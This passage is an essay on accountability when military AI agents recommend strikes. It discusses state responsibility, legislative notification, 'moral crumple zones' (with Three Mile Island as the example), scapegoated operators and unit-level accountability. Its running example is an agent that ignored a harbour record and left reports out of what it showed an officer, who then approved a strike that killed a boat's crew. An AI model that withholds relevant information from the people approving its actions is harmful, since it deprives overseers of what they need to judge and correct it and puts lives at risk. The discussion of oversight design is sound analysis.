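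States have less scope to avoid responsibility. Malik and colleagues explain that, under the international rules on state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its own organs, including its armed forces, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But it can keep all the records secret from its own public. To prevent this, they propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber weapons that act without approval for each engagement. They examined six oversight bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Their proposal wouldn't cover an agent that only recommends targets.

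"Responsibility" has several meanings in these arguments, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates four gaps: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation for the public, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. Naming an Accountable Officer gives investigators someone to question, but that officer may be unable to explain why the agent ignored the harbour record. The main benefit probably comes before the agent is used, because a person who expects to answer for it has a reason to demand better tests. The officer also needs the power to delay its use if the results are bad.

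### Blame without control

The person nearest to a failure may be blamed for it, which is the opposite danger to having nobody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and the tank they used to estimate it misled them. Managers had also put off repairing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the design and the managers' decisions had made their mistakes much more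 likely.

An officer who approves an agent's recommendations could easily end up in the same position. *Meaningful human command* (2023) lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: control over one's own decisions, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act. It calls a soldier who has lost these through a diminished role in a decision system a "cooked apple" rather than a bad one. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) adds that some operators may understand the situation but feel like a cog in the machine, and that taking the blame can cause them moral injury. In the strait, an officer who had two minutes and could not see the omitted reports had the formal power to refuse but little reason to do so.

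*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) traces this kind of scapegoating to designs that give people too little time and awareness to intervene. Those designs have to be fixed before an accident, since a fair investigation afterwards can't bring back the boat's crew. Concern about scapegoating shouldn't become a general excuse, though, because some officers do have control, such as one who had an hour and a link to the harbour record but opened nothing.

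Investigators could test which description fits by mixing the case into routine work for 20 similar officers who don't know what happened, with the same screen and time limit. If 17 of them also approved the strike, punishing the original officer would be unfair and would leave the cause in place. If only three did, the officer probably fell below the normal standard.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes assessing accountability for the military unit as a whole, because its people and machines work as a team. This suits errors caused by time limits, screens and staffing, which no single officer controls. A unit can lose permission to use an agent or have to change how it works. But if only the unit is accountable, each member may assume that someone else is checking.

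A headquarters could combine unit accountability with personal duties by having the commander sign a statement before the agent enters service. In it, the commander would confirm that approving officers have enough time, can see what the agent left out and may refuse without penalty. After a bad strike, investigators could use the statement to identify who had accepted the two-minute limit.
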